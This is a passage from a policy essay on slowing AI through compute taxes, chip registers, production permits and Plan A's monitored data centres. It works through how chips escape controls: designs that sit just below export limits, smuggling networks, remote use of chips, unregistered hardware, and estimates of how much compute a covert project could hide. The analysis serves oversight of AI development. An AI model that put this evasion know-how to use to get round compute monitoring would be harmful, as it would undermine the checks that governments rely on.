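| 4 | 24 | 44 | 45% | 29 |
| 5 | 17 | 37 | 54% | 20 |

The two taxes cost buyers the same at the start. After five years the fixed tax makes up more than half of what they pay, while the percentage tax still makes up 17 per cent. The fixed tax also keeps the price from ever falling below 20, however cheap the hardware becomes.

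By year five the fixed tax equals a percentage tax of 119 per cent. With e = 1 and effective compute doubling every 2.9 months, the delay to capability has grown from 23 days at the start to just over three months. After ten years buyers pay eight times the untaxed price, and the delay is almost nine months.

The fixed tax slows growth only a little in its early years. To cut the growth of computing power from threefold to twofold a year, the government had to raise the price multiplier by half every year, but the fixed tax raises it by only 7 per cent in the first year and 19 per cent in the fifth. A government that wanted to slow growth sharply from the start would need a tax larger than 20, or one that rises over time.

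The tax also has to apply to computing itself, because the number of machines can fall while their total power grows. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, reports that the number of processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. A fixed tax on each unit would have raised less money in 2025 than in 2019, despite a boom in computing.

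Electricity is easy to meter, but taxing it has a similar problem. If a new chip does twice as much work per kilowatt-hour, the tax on each operation halves. Virginia now has a temporary surtax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026), and Leddy reports that Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a federal tax of 1 cent. For a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, including its share of the cooling, Virginia's surtax would come to about $145 a year. The budget deal that created the surtax also kept data centres' exemption from sales tax until 2035. At the state's basic rate of 5.3 per cent, that exemption saves $1,590 on a $30,000 chip, or about eleven years of the surtax.

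Irwin and colleagues think a tax on FLOP may be easier to audit than a tax on tokens, but they object that it measures the wrong thing. If a company finds a way to produce 1,000 tokens with half the computation, its tax halves even though those tokens can replace just as much human work. They are open to combining the two taxes. A high tax on computation gives developers another reason to look for better algorithms, which it doesn't tax, and this weakens it as a way to slow capability.

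### Who pays while chips are scarce

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so on average a product that sold for $40,000 cost about $10,000 to make. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, kept 58.7 per cent of its revenue as operating profit between July and September, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

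TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes were still in short supply in the third quarter, as was CoWoS, the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of about 106,000 wafers a month for packaging capacity in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. New equipment takes up to eight months to arrive.

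Suppose the factories can deliver a million chips this year, and Nvidia can sell all of them if each costs the buyer $40,000. A worldwide 20 per cent tax doesn't change what buyers are willing to pay, so Nvidia has to cut its own price to $33,333, and the government gets the other $6,667. That price is still about $23,000 more than each chip costs to make, so Nvidia sells the full million.

In Nvidia's latest quarter, such a tax would have raised about $18 billion and cut the company's operating profit from $77.5 billion to about $60 billion. The rate could have reached roughly 250 per cent before Nvidia lost money.

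In practice, Nvidia may charge less than it could. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* quotes Nvidia executive Colette Kress describing demand as "far exceeding supply". If customers are queuing at the current price, Nvidia can add the tax to it. Some customers will drop out, but others in the queue will take their place, so buyers pay the tax instead of Nvidia and the number of chips sold stays the same.

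A recent export rule supports this. In November 2026 the US government restricted the supply of advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies thought this might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Nvidia can replace that much lost business, it can presumably also replace the customers that a modest tax would put off.

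If only one country taxes chips, its buyers pay most of the tax. Suppose American buyers owe 25 per cent and foreign buyers owe nothing. Nvidia has no reason to give Americans a discount, because it can sell the same chips abroad at the full price. American companies therefore buy fewer chips, but the world total hardly changes.

A tax reduces the total supply of chips later, when companies decide how much capacity to add. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers at $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier. About $203 billion of that is for the financial year that begins in early 2027, so a tax introduced now would have little effect on next year's supply and more on orders for later years. A company that builds a factory also has to consider chip prices after the shortage ends.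 Competition may have reduced margins by then, and a tax that makers can easily afford today could make the factory unprofitable.

CCIA estimates that a 25 per cent US tariff on chips and servers would raise the cost of building data centres by 15.6 per cent. It says this would put about $900 billion of planned US investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, or roughly $180 billion a year. The association's members include Amazon and Google, which would pay the tariff. Some of the lost investment would move to other countries. Even if the whole world faced the same cost increase, the delay formula with e = 1 gives a delay of only about 18 days.

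Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on chip makers separately from a tax on chip owners. Like other windfall taxes, the tax on makers can take excess profit without reducing production, so it raises money efficiently but does little to slow AI.

### Measuring computing power

Albrecht asks whether a compute tax should apply to a chip that renders a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. He expects that companies would relabel their computing to escape a narrow definition, and that a broad one would cover everything with a processor. Exempting each owner's first few hundred powerful chips could solve part of this problem, because lawmakers would not have to decide whether a laptop does AI. However, large owners might then split themselves into many small ones.

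The law also needs a unit of computing power. For export controls, the US Commerce Department uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of about 16,000, so the maker can't change the chip's TPP by advertising its speed on shorter numbers.

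The export rule of November 2026 applies the same unit to whole data centres. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if a data centre, or several linked ones, will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. An ownership tax could use the same calculation. At 7.5 cents per unit of TPP, the annual tax would be $1,200 for each H100 and $900,000 for a data centre of that size.

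TPP still favours some designs. A chip that performs 4,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers also scores 16,000. For the same tax, a developer whose model works well with 4-bit numbers gets four times as many operations as a developer whose model needs 16-bit numbers. The tax would therefore speed up the existing move to shorter numbers.

A chip's performance also depends on its memory, because a chip running a model often spends more time fetching data than calculating. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but reads from memory slightly faster, so it is good for running models and poor for training them. A tax on TPP alone would cost the owner of an H20 about $180 a year, compared with $1,200 for an H100. Such a tax would slow training much more than use, which suits a government worried about capability but not one worried about jobs.

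Nvidia designed the H20 in response to US export limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 the government extended the restrictions to cover such chips. The H20 followed, with a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the new limits of 2,400. The government blocked the H20 as well in April 2025. The current rules leave less room for designing chips to fall just below a limit, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump introduces 25% tariff on export of chips* interprets them as an implicit ban on cut-down chips.

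A tax can avoid much of this problem if it rises smoothly. Suppose the tax is $6,000 on a $30,000 chip with a TPP of 16,000, and nothing on a chip with any lower score. A maker who slows the chip by 1 per cent gives up perhaps $300 of value but saves the buyer $6,000. If the tax is instead 37.5 cents per unit of TPP, the same change saves only $60, which is less than the value lost.

A use tax also requires a record of what the chips did. Cloud companies already bill by the hour, so the simplest method is to multiply hours by the chips' rated speed. But chips rarely reach that speed, and a developer whose software reaches 50 per cent of it would pay half as much per useful operation as one whose software reaches 25 per cent. Counting the actual operations would be more precise, but it would require trustworthy meters in the chips or access to the developer's software.

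### Higher rates for larger models

Two early proposals would concentrate the tax on the largest models. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz responded to a suggestion to tax every request that a program sends to a language model. He objected that a fixed charge per request would encourage developers to build the most powerful model they could and fit more work into each request, so that each one was worth the tax.

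Zvi preferred a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size. In an invented example, the rate could be 5 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP, 20 per cent for 10^26 and 80 per cent for 10^27. If the runs cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion before tax, the developers would owe $500,000, $20 million and $800 million. Small models would stay cheap for everyday work. He also thought large training runs would be easier to find than individual uses of a model, and that an inspector who found a model in use could ask whether anyone had paid tax on it. He suggested taxing chips as well, at sale, every year or both, partly to help governments track them. But he warned that AI taxes in general would be hard to enforce and seemed to need international agreement, which would be difficult to get.

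Joshua Sammet and William Wale wrote a more detailed tax proposal for an AI governance hackathon. Their formula multiplies a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns) by the bytes of training data and by a price that depends on the type of data. It then subtracts an allowance, so small models are not taxed.

They set the price so that a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 45 terabytes of text, would owe $1 billion. A model with 800,000 parameters that detects skin cancer, trained on 7.2 gigabytes of images, would owe 73 cents, even without the allowance. A developer that continues training an existing model would pay only the difference between the new total and the old one, so it couldn't split a large run into ten small ones and claim the allowance each time.

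The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its data, so this formula is close to a flat tax on training FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples both the computation and the tax. The average rate rises with size only because of the allowance. For a rate like the one Zvi had in mind, the tax would have to rise faster than the computation.

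The formula also depends heavily on what counts as data. The 45 terabytes in the example were the raw text collected for GPT-3. OpenAI filtered that text to about 570 gigabytes before training, and the tax on the filtered text would have been less than $13 million instead of $1 billion. A developer could also train on the same data several times without paying more, or use reinforcement learning, which needs far less collected text.

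Both proposals base the tax on absolute size, but the danger may depend more on whether a model is the first of its size. The tenth company to train a model of a given size adds much less risk than the first, because people already have experience with such models. A government could account for this by raising the tax-free allowance as the largest models grow, so that companies pay only for models close to the largest in existence. The tax would then slow the leading companies more than those catching up.

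### The 15 per cent levy and the 25 per cent tariff

The United States has tried charging for AI chips, though not to slow AI. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. The Tax Policy Center called this effectively an export tax and pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It cited an estimate of about $2 billion in revenue and expected buyers to avoid some of the charge through middlemen and smuggling. Nvidia said in its accounts later that month that the government had not yet published a rule requiring the payment.

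The next version was a tax on imports. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The chips must first pass through the United States for independent testing, and the H200 incurs a 25 per cent tariff when it enters the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Sales to China can't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States.

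CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, but has now stopped shipping them. If the tariff applied to that whole amount, it raised about $600 million that quarter. The tariff's effect on sales is impossible to isolate, because Washington and Beijing were also limiting the number of chips sold. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by May, Washington had licensed 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

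The same tariff applies to some chips that stay in the United States. Buchwald and Eadicicco (2026), in *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*, name the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) lists the technical limits, which form two narrow bands:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
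- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory speed between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

These bands closely fit the H200 and the MI325X. The tariff does not apply to Nvidia's more powerful B200, whose TPP of about 36,000 is outside both bands.

The exemptions are also very broad. They cover research and development, start-ups with less than $1 billion in revenue, repairs, the public sector, and most consumer and industrial uses. Data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI are exempt too. A small data centre can therefore owe the tariff on chips that a large one imports tax-free, whereas a government trying to slow the most powerful models would want the reverse.

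As a result, importers paid hardly any tariff on the $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25 per cent tariff on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion. Because so little of the trade was taxed, the tariff provides no real evidence about how a broad chip tax would affect AI.

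The exemption for data centres may not last. A review that could remove it was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). CCIA wrote in October that the administration was reportedly preparing a second round of tariffs that would include servers. A separate set of tariffs, announced in late November, exempts chips and servers from most countries, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. The final decision on those tariffs is due by 11 March 2027.

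Even a broad chip tariff might not slow AI for long. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in September that companies producing in the United States would not have to pay it, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Chip makers could avoid the tariff by building more American factories. If those factories added to world capacity instead of replacing plants elsewhere, the tariff would eventually make chips more plentiful.

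## Registering AI chips

A chip register would list every chip above a certain performance with its owner and address, much as governments already list cars. It would hardly slow AI on its own, but a yearly tax on owners or a quota would be very hard to enforce without one. Both require a record of who owns each chip for as long as it works. If a company may own 100,000 chips, for example, regulators must be able to find out that it owns 130,000. A tariff doesn't require a record of what happens to a chip after it crosses the border, because the importer pays once.

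### One chip from factory to scrapyard

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international register in which chip makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. The table follows one chip through such a register. The exact division of duties is illustrative.

| Stage | What goes into the register | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
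| Factory | Serial number, model, rated performance | Chip maker and packaging company |
| First sale | Buyer's legal name and real owner, destination | Seller and buyer, separately |
| Installation | Address, server number, date the tax starts | Data-centre operator |
| Resale or move | New owner or new address | Both parties, before the chip moves |
| Inspection | Chips found, missing or unlisted | Inspector |
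| Scrapping | Proof of destruction | Owner and recycler |

The first count matters most, since nobody will look for a chip that never received a number. Inspectors can check the count against the number of silicon wafers the factory uses, each of which holds about 60 chips the size of an H100. If a factory processes 1,000 wafers and 70 per cent of the chips work, it should register 42,000. If it registers 40,000, it has to explain the other 2,000. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so the maker could also build a secret key into each chip, which lets the chip sign a message in a way that no other chip can.

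A new chip is often sold several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia may sell chips to a server builder, which puts eight in each machine and sells the machines to a cloud company. If the buyer and seller report each sale separately, both would have to lie for a false entry to go unnoticed.

Once chips are installed, the site's electricity meter provides another check. Ten thousand registered chips that each draw 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, use 15 megawatts. If the site draws 22 megawatts, the other seven could be powering ordinary servers or about 4,700 unregistered chips.

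When chips are resold, the law could make the seller keep paying the tax until the new owner confirms the purchase. This would give the seller a reason to report the sale and to avoid buyers who might disappear. Scrapping needs a similar rule, because an owner who falsely declared 1,000 working chips broken would save $1.2 million a year at the $1,200 rate. The tax should continue until a recycler confirms that the chips were destroyed or the maker takes them back.

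Inspectors can check a sample of chips rather than every one. If 5 per cent of the chips listed at a site are missing, a random sample of 60 serial numbers will include a missing one about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent are missing, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance of detection. This method finds smuggled chips, which are on the list but not in the building. Tax evasion usually involves chips that are in the building but not on the list, so inspectors also have to open racks at random and check the serial numbers inside against the list.

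Inspections have to be unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a bill now before Congress mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give a company time to move incriminating hardware. Rehman has no legal background, but nuclear inspectors make surprise visits to prevent this kind of concealment.

### Why chips are easier to trace than software

A chip can be in only one place, whereas anyone can copy data or software in seconds, and the owner may never notice. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern: large amounts of it are detectable, governments can deny access to it, it is measurable, and few companies supply it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so TSMC's records would cover most new entries in a register.

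The largest sites are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems that have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find these sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers quickly recognised the buildings from above.

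Outside observers still miss a great deal. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 systems, but the paper estimates that these make up only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis with company announcements, and finds inconsistencies at both.

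Even at a known site, the number of chips is an estimate. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lowered the figure for Huawei's Horinger site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. At a tax of $1,200 per H100-equivalent, that correction would lower the bill by almost $10 million. Satellites could therefore expose a company that registers 10,000 chips and builds a data center for 100,000, but probably not one that leaves a tenth of its chips unregistered.

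### Chips the register would miss

An inspector can quickly confirm that a listed chip is where it should be, but confirming that no unlisted chips exist is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

The register would initially miss some chips that were bought before it opened. Makers' sales records identify the first buyers but not all later ones. A government could give owners a few months to register old chips without penalty, then ban the repair and resale of any that remain unregistered. As long as total computing power keeps tripling every year, the old chips that stay unregistered will soon make up a small share of it.

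A registry would need a threshold that either includes or exempts consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for video games, has about a third of an H100's total processing performance. At 7.5 cents per unit, a gamer would owe nearly $400 a year on a card that originally cost about $1,600. Exempting such cards would be popular and would do little to help anyone train a large model in secret. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that small chips lose much of their theoretical power to slow connections and limited memory. The largest successful training run spread over several locations reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, and it used dedicated AI chips.

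Alexander also cites an estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Running a finished model takes much less computing power, and a few gaming cards can be enough for a small one. The exemption would therefore weaken a tax meant to slow the use of AI more than one meant to slow the development of more capable models.

Smuggling provides the best evidence of how chips escape controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. The range is wide partly because nobody keeps a list of where exported chips are.

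In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One of the accused was Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). A November 2025 indictment described shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. Senator Mike Rounds's office counts at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

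The Supermicro case points to a weakness in a register, because server builders are among the companies that would have to report sales. Requiring separate reports from buyer and seller wouldn't expose a false report if the two were working together. Only a visit to the reported address would show that the machines weren't there.

A forbidden user can also use a chip remotely, without moving it. The White House official Michael Kratsios believes that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or located in Thailand and used remotely, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If the chips were in Thailand, they could all have been at their registered addresses. An ownership tax would still work if Thailand charged it, because the owner would owe the same amount whoever used the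 chips. A limit on each developer's compute would fail unless the register also named cloud companies' customers.

### When hiding a chip pays

Suppose a company keeps 10,000 chips off the register and saves $1,200 a year on each, or $12 million in total. If the chance of detection is p and the penalty, including the unpaid tax, is F, the company expects to lose p × F. Hiding the chips pays unless

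p × F > tax saved.

With a 5 per cent chance of detection in a year, the penalty has to exceed $240 million, or $24,000 per chip. With a 20 per cent chance, it has to exceed $60 million.

Confiscation is an obvious penalty, since a new chip is worth about $30,000. It deters less as the chip ages and as the tax rises. The table assumes that chips lose 30 per cent of their value every year, and shows how likely detection must be for the threat of confiscation to outweigh one year's tax.

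| Yearly tax per chip | New chip, worth $30,000 | Four-year-old chip, worth $7,200 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 4% | 17% |
| $6,000 | 20% | 83% |
| $12,000 | 40% | Confiscation is never enough |

A lasting slowdown needs a tax that keeps rising, so confiscation would become less effective as the government came to rely on it more. A fine of five times the unpaid tax avoids this problem because it grows with the tax rate, so the chance of detection needed to deter evasion stays at 20 per cent. But a shell company with no assets can't pay a large fine, which is another reason to keep the last reliable owner liable.

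Paying informers could raise the chance of detection more cheaply than hiring inspectors. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that has passed the Senate but not the House, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected for illegal chip exports. Under a similar rule for taxes, an employee who exposed the company in the example could receive $24 million or more from a $240 million fine. The company would need people to install and repair its ten thousand chips. If 20 employees know about the fraud and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 33 per cent. A fine of about three times the tax would then be enough.

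These calculations assume that a company cares only about the average result. A listed company such as Google would also worry about its reputation and about prison sentences for its managers, so it would probably pay a modest tax even if detection were unlikely. Smugglers also have more to gain than tax evaders. If a banned buyer pays $10,000 above the normal price, smuggling one chip earns about as much as evading a $1,200 annual tax for eight years. The smuggling figures therefore probably overstate how many owners would evade a low tax, though they may be a fair guide to how many would evade a very high one.

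### Plan A and its monitored data centres

*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a much stricter system. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing to develop AI, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, does not arrive until 2040. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to know where the other's chips are.

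Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how registration would work. Alexander wrote parts of the plan, though he isn't listed as an author. Factories would send new chips only to licensed customers, and the two governments would search for the chips already sold. Most of these are in sites too big to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. The planners expect the search to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

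Each government would then move the chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", that the other country's auditors could enter. The sites would need strong protection against cyberattack. Owners would need permission to resell a chip. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Eventually either country could halt the chips remotely, and they would rely on cruder off switches until that technology was ready. Auditors would also check what the chips were computing, which a simple tax on chip ownership doesn't require.

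The plan's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 per cent interval, so the planners see a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it. Their median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 per cent of the roughly 200 million that exist in the scenario at the start of 2029. The median doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The planners say that team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

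Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in monitored sites. That doesn't follow from the supplement's range, which is a share of the world's compute, not China's. If China held 10 per cent of the world's compute and hid 1.4 per cent of the world's compute, it would be hiding 14 per cent of its own.

Gaps of this size would be tolerable for a tax, because losing 1.5 per cent of the base costs little revenue and hardly changes the pace of AI. They matter far more if the aim is to prevent a dangerous project. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, which are slower than H100s, to train a frontier model. The median hidden project would have more than seven times as many H100-equivalents. The planners calculate that a project with a hidden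 1.5 per cent would still need more than a decade to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive lead. That holds only if better algorithms don't reach the project, which the register does nothing to prevent.

### Chips and Xanax

Critics called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia", and Alexander replied that the United States already regulates some medicines similarly. Factories that make Xanax, an anxiety drug that can be addictive, have to register and accept inspections. So do pharmacies, which also enter each sale in a database that doctors in the state can consult. A month's supply still costs about $14. The rules waste doctors' and patients' time, and shortages sometimes occur, but most people never notice the system. Chip factories should be easier to supervise, because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

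He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year, so a 3 per cent increase would be offset in about a month. The industry would go from an average regulatory burden to one heavier than in about 95 per cent of American industries. Alexander himself estimated a move from the 40th percentile to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted expected one from the 20th to the 95th.

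A chip register is less intrusive than the medicine system in that private individuals rarely buy AI chips, whereas the pharmacy database contains patients' names. But the history of controlled medicines shows that good records are not enough. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's database recorded shipments of 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, during the opioid epidemic. The government knew which pharmacies were receiving implausible quantities but mostly failed to act in time.

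Alexander answers the surveillance objection partly by arguing that the surveillance already exists. Banks report suspicious customers. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chip makers to check their customers, and their customers' customers, under its rules for selling certain chips to China. OpenAI staff had debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada. These examples show that a chip register would add little to existing monitoring, though that won't reassure people who dislike the monitoring already in place.

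An online review of Plan A, *AI 2040*, raises a more specific objection. The monitored sites would make nearly all AI use physically accessible to governments as readable text. If most work and private planning goes through AI by then, that text would include most of people's secrets. Plan A promises that some services will keep no record of users' requests. But according to the review, the full guarantee covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion have no such protection. The review also finds no mechanism to make either government keep the promise.

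One of the planners replied that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of AI use had this protection, and argued that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. That leaves the question of enforcement open. The objection is strong against monitoring what chips compute but much weaker against keeping a list of their owners and addresses, which is all an ownership tax requires. But a government with that list could add monitoring later with far less effort.

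### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have come close to requiring chip tracking to stop smuggling. On 3 December 2026, the Chip Security Act received the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

The act would tell the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether advanced chips sent abroad have gone to countries such as China. The version that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March gives the department a year to do so. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as possible methods. The department can choose a weak method.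 According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version does not make location tracking or remote shut-off compulsory, accepts some of the companies' existing security practices, and lets the department waive rules that would harm American competitiveness. The bill also calls for rules on reporting unauthorised moves and changes of user, which a register needs to record when chips are resold.

A trusted server can check that a chip is nearby by timing its reply to a message. The chip signs the reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within four milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai can't answer a server in Singapore that quickly. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because the network may just have been busy. Anyone who extracts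 the key can also pose as the chip from somewhere else.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could comply. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require its neocloud customers outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to install software that can report the location of Nvidia's processors for government audits.

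The act covers only chips that go abroad, which is its main gap as a basis for a tax. A company with a million chips in Texas would have nothing to report, so a US tax on chip ownership would need a separate law to register those chips.

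## Limits on chip production and data centres

A tax sets the price of computing power and lets companies decide how much to buy. With a production limit, the government fixes how many chips factories may make each year, and the price adjusts. While chips are scarce, a limit set below the factories' capacity slows AI deployment much more than a tax, because it reduces the number of chips made that year, while a tax mostly reduces Nvidia's profit.

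### One year under a limit

Suppose factories could make a million identical chips this year and the government allows 800,000. It issues 800,000 permits, and no chip may leave the factory without one linked to its serial number. Inspectors compare the permits with the silicon wafers the factory has processed. Each permit should cover a quantity of computing power rather than one chip, or makers would use each permit for the largest chip they could build.

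Suppose Nvidia could have sold a million chips at $40,000 each, but permits limit it to 800,000. If the elasticity of demand is −1, the price rises to $50,000. The extra $10,000 is the value of a permit, and it has the same effect on buyers as a 25 per cent tax. Buyers pay it however the government distributes the permits, but the method of distribution determines who receives the permits' total value of $8 billion.

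| Who gets the permits | Price a buyer without permits pays | Who receives the $8bn | Nvidia's margin over production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $40,000 | – | $30bn |
| Highest bidders at an auction | $50,000 | Government | $24bn |
| Chip makers, free | $50,000 | Nvidia | $32bn |
| AI developers, free | $50,000 | Developers | $24bn |

The second and fourth rows assume that Nvidia keeps charging $40,000. It has so few competitors that it could raise its price and take part of the permits' value.

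Trading moves permits to the companies that want them most, without changing the total number of chips. A university that would get $45,000 worth of use from a chip would gain $5,000 by using a free permit and $10,000 by selling it, so it would sell.

The limit also avoids a problem with the rising tax, whose rate had to increase every year at a pace that depended on an uncertain elasticity. With a limit, the government allows twofold growth a year instead of threefold, and the permit price rises as far as needed. After three years, the delay to capability is the same five to 13 months. But the government no longer knows what the policy will cost, and if the elasticity e is 0.5, buyers will by then be paying more than 11 times the unrestricted price.

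### Free permits for AI use

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits for inference, with no limit on training. Its aims are more efficient AI, lower emissions and a better chance for small companies, so a slowdown is at most a side effect. Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances of electrical power, which they could use, sell or save for later years. Free allowances give companies less reason to move abroad than auctioned ones would.

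Carbon markets use two main methods to divide free permits. Under grandfathering, each company gets a fixed share of what it used in the past, such as 90 per cent. Under benchmarking, which Bornstein and Bedi prefer, a company gets

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the computation a company performs, the benchmark is the power an efficient company would need per FLOP, and the assistance factor lets the government favour or penalise particular companies. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation, and the assistance factor is 1. Each receives 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 80 and sells 20 to the other, which needs 120.

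But if both companies double their computation, each receives 200 allowances the next time the government calculates them. The system rewards efficiency but doesn't cap AI use. More efficient chips perform more operations with the same power, so a falling benchmark doesn't necessarily reduce total FLOP, although Bornstein and Bedi expect it to.

They also prove that a company uses less computation under their system. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP has an error of x^(−k), where k measures how quickly more computation improves the result, and pays a for each FLOP. It chooses

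x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) without permits, and x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with them,

where b is the permit price. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, use falls from 1 to 0.5. The number of free permits doesn't appear in the result, because using a permit always means giving up the chance to sell it. A tax of b per FLOP would therefore have exactly the same effect. But the proof takes a positive permit price as given, and benchmarking could supply so many permits that the price drops to zero. And since training needs no permits, a developer could use any idle machines to train its next model.

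### Plan A's fourfold limit

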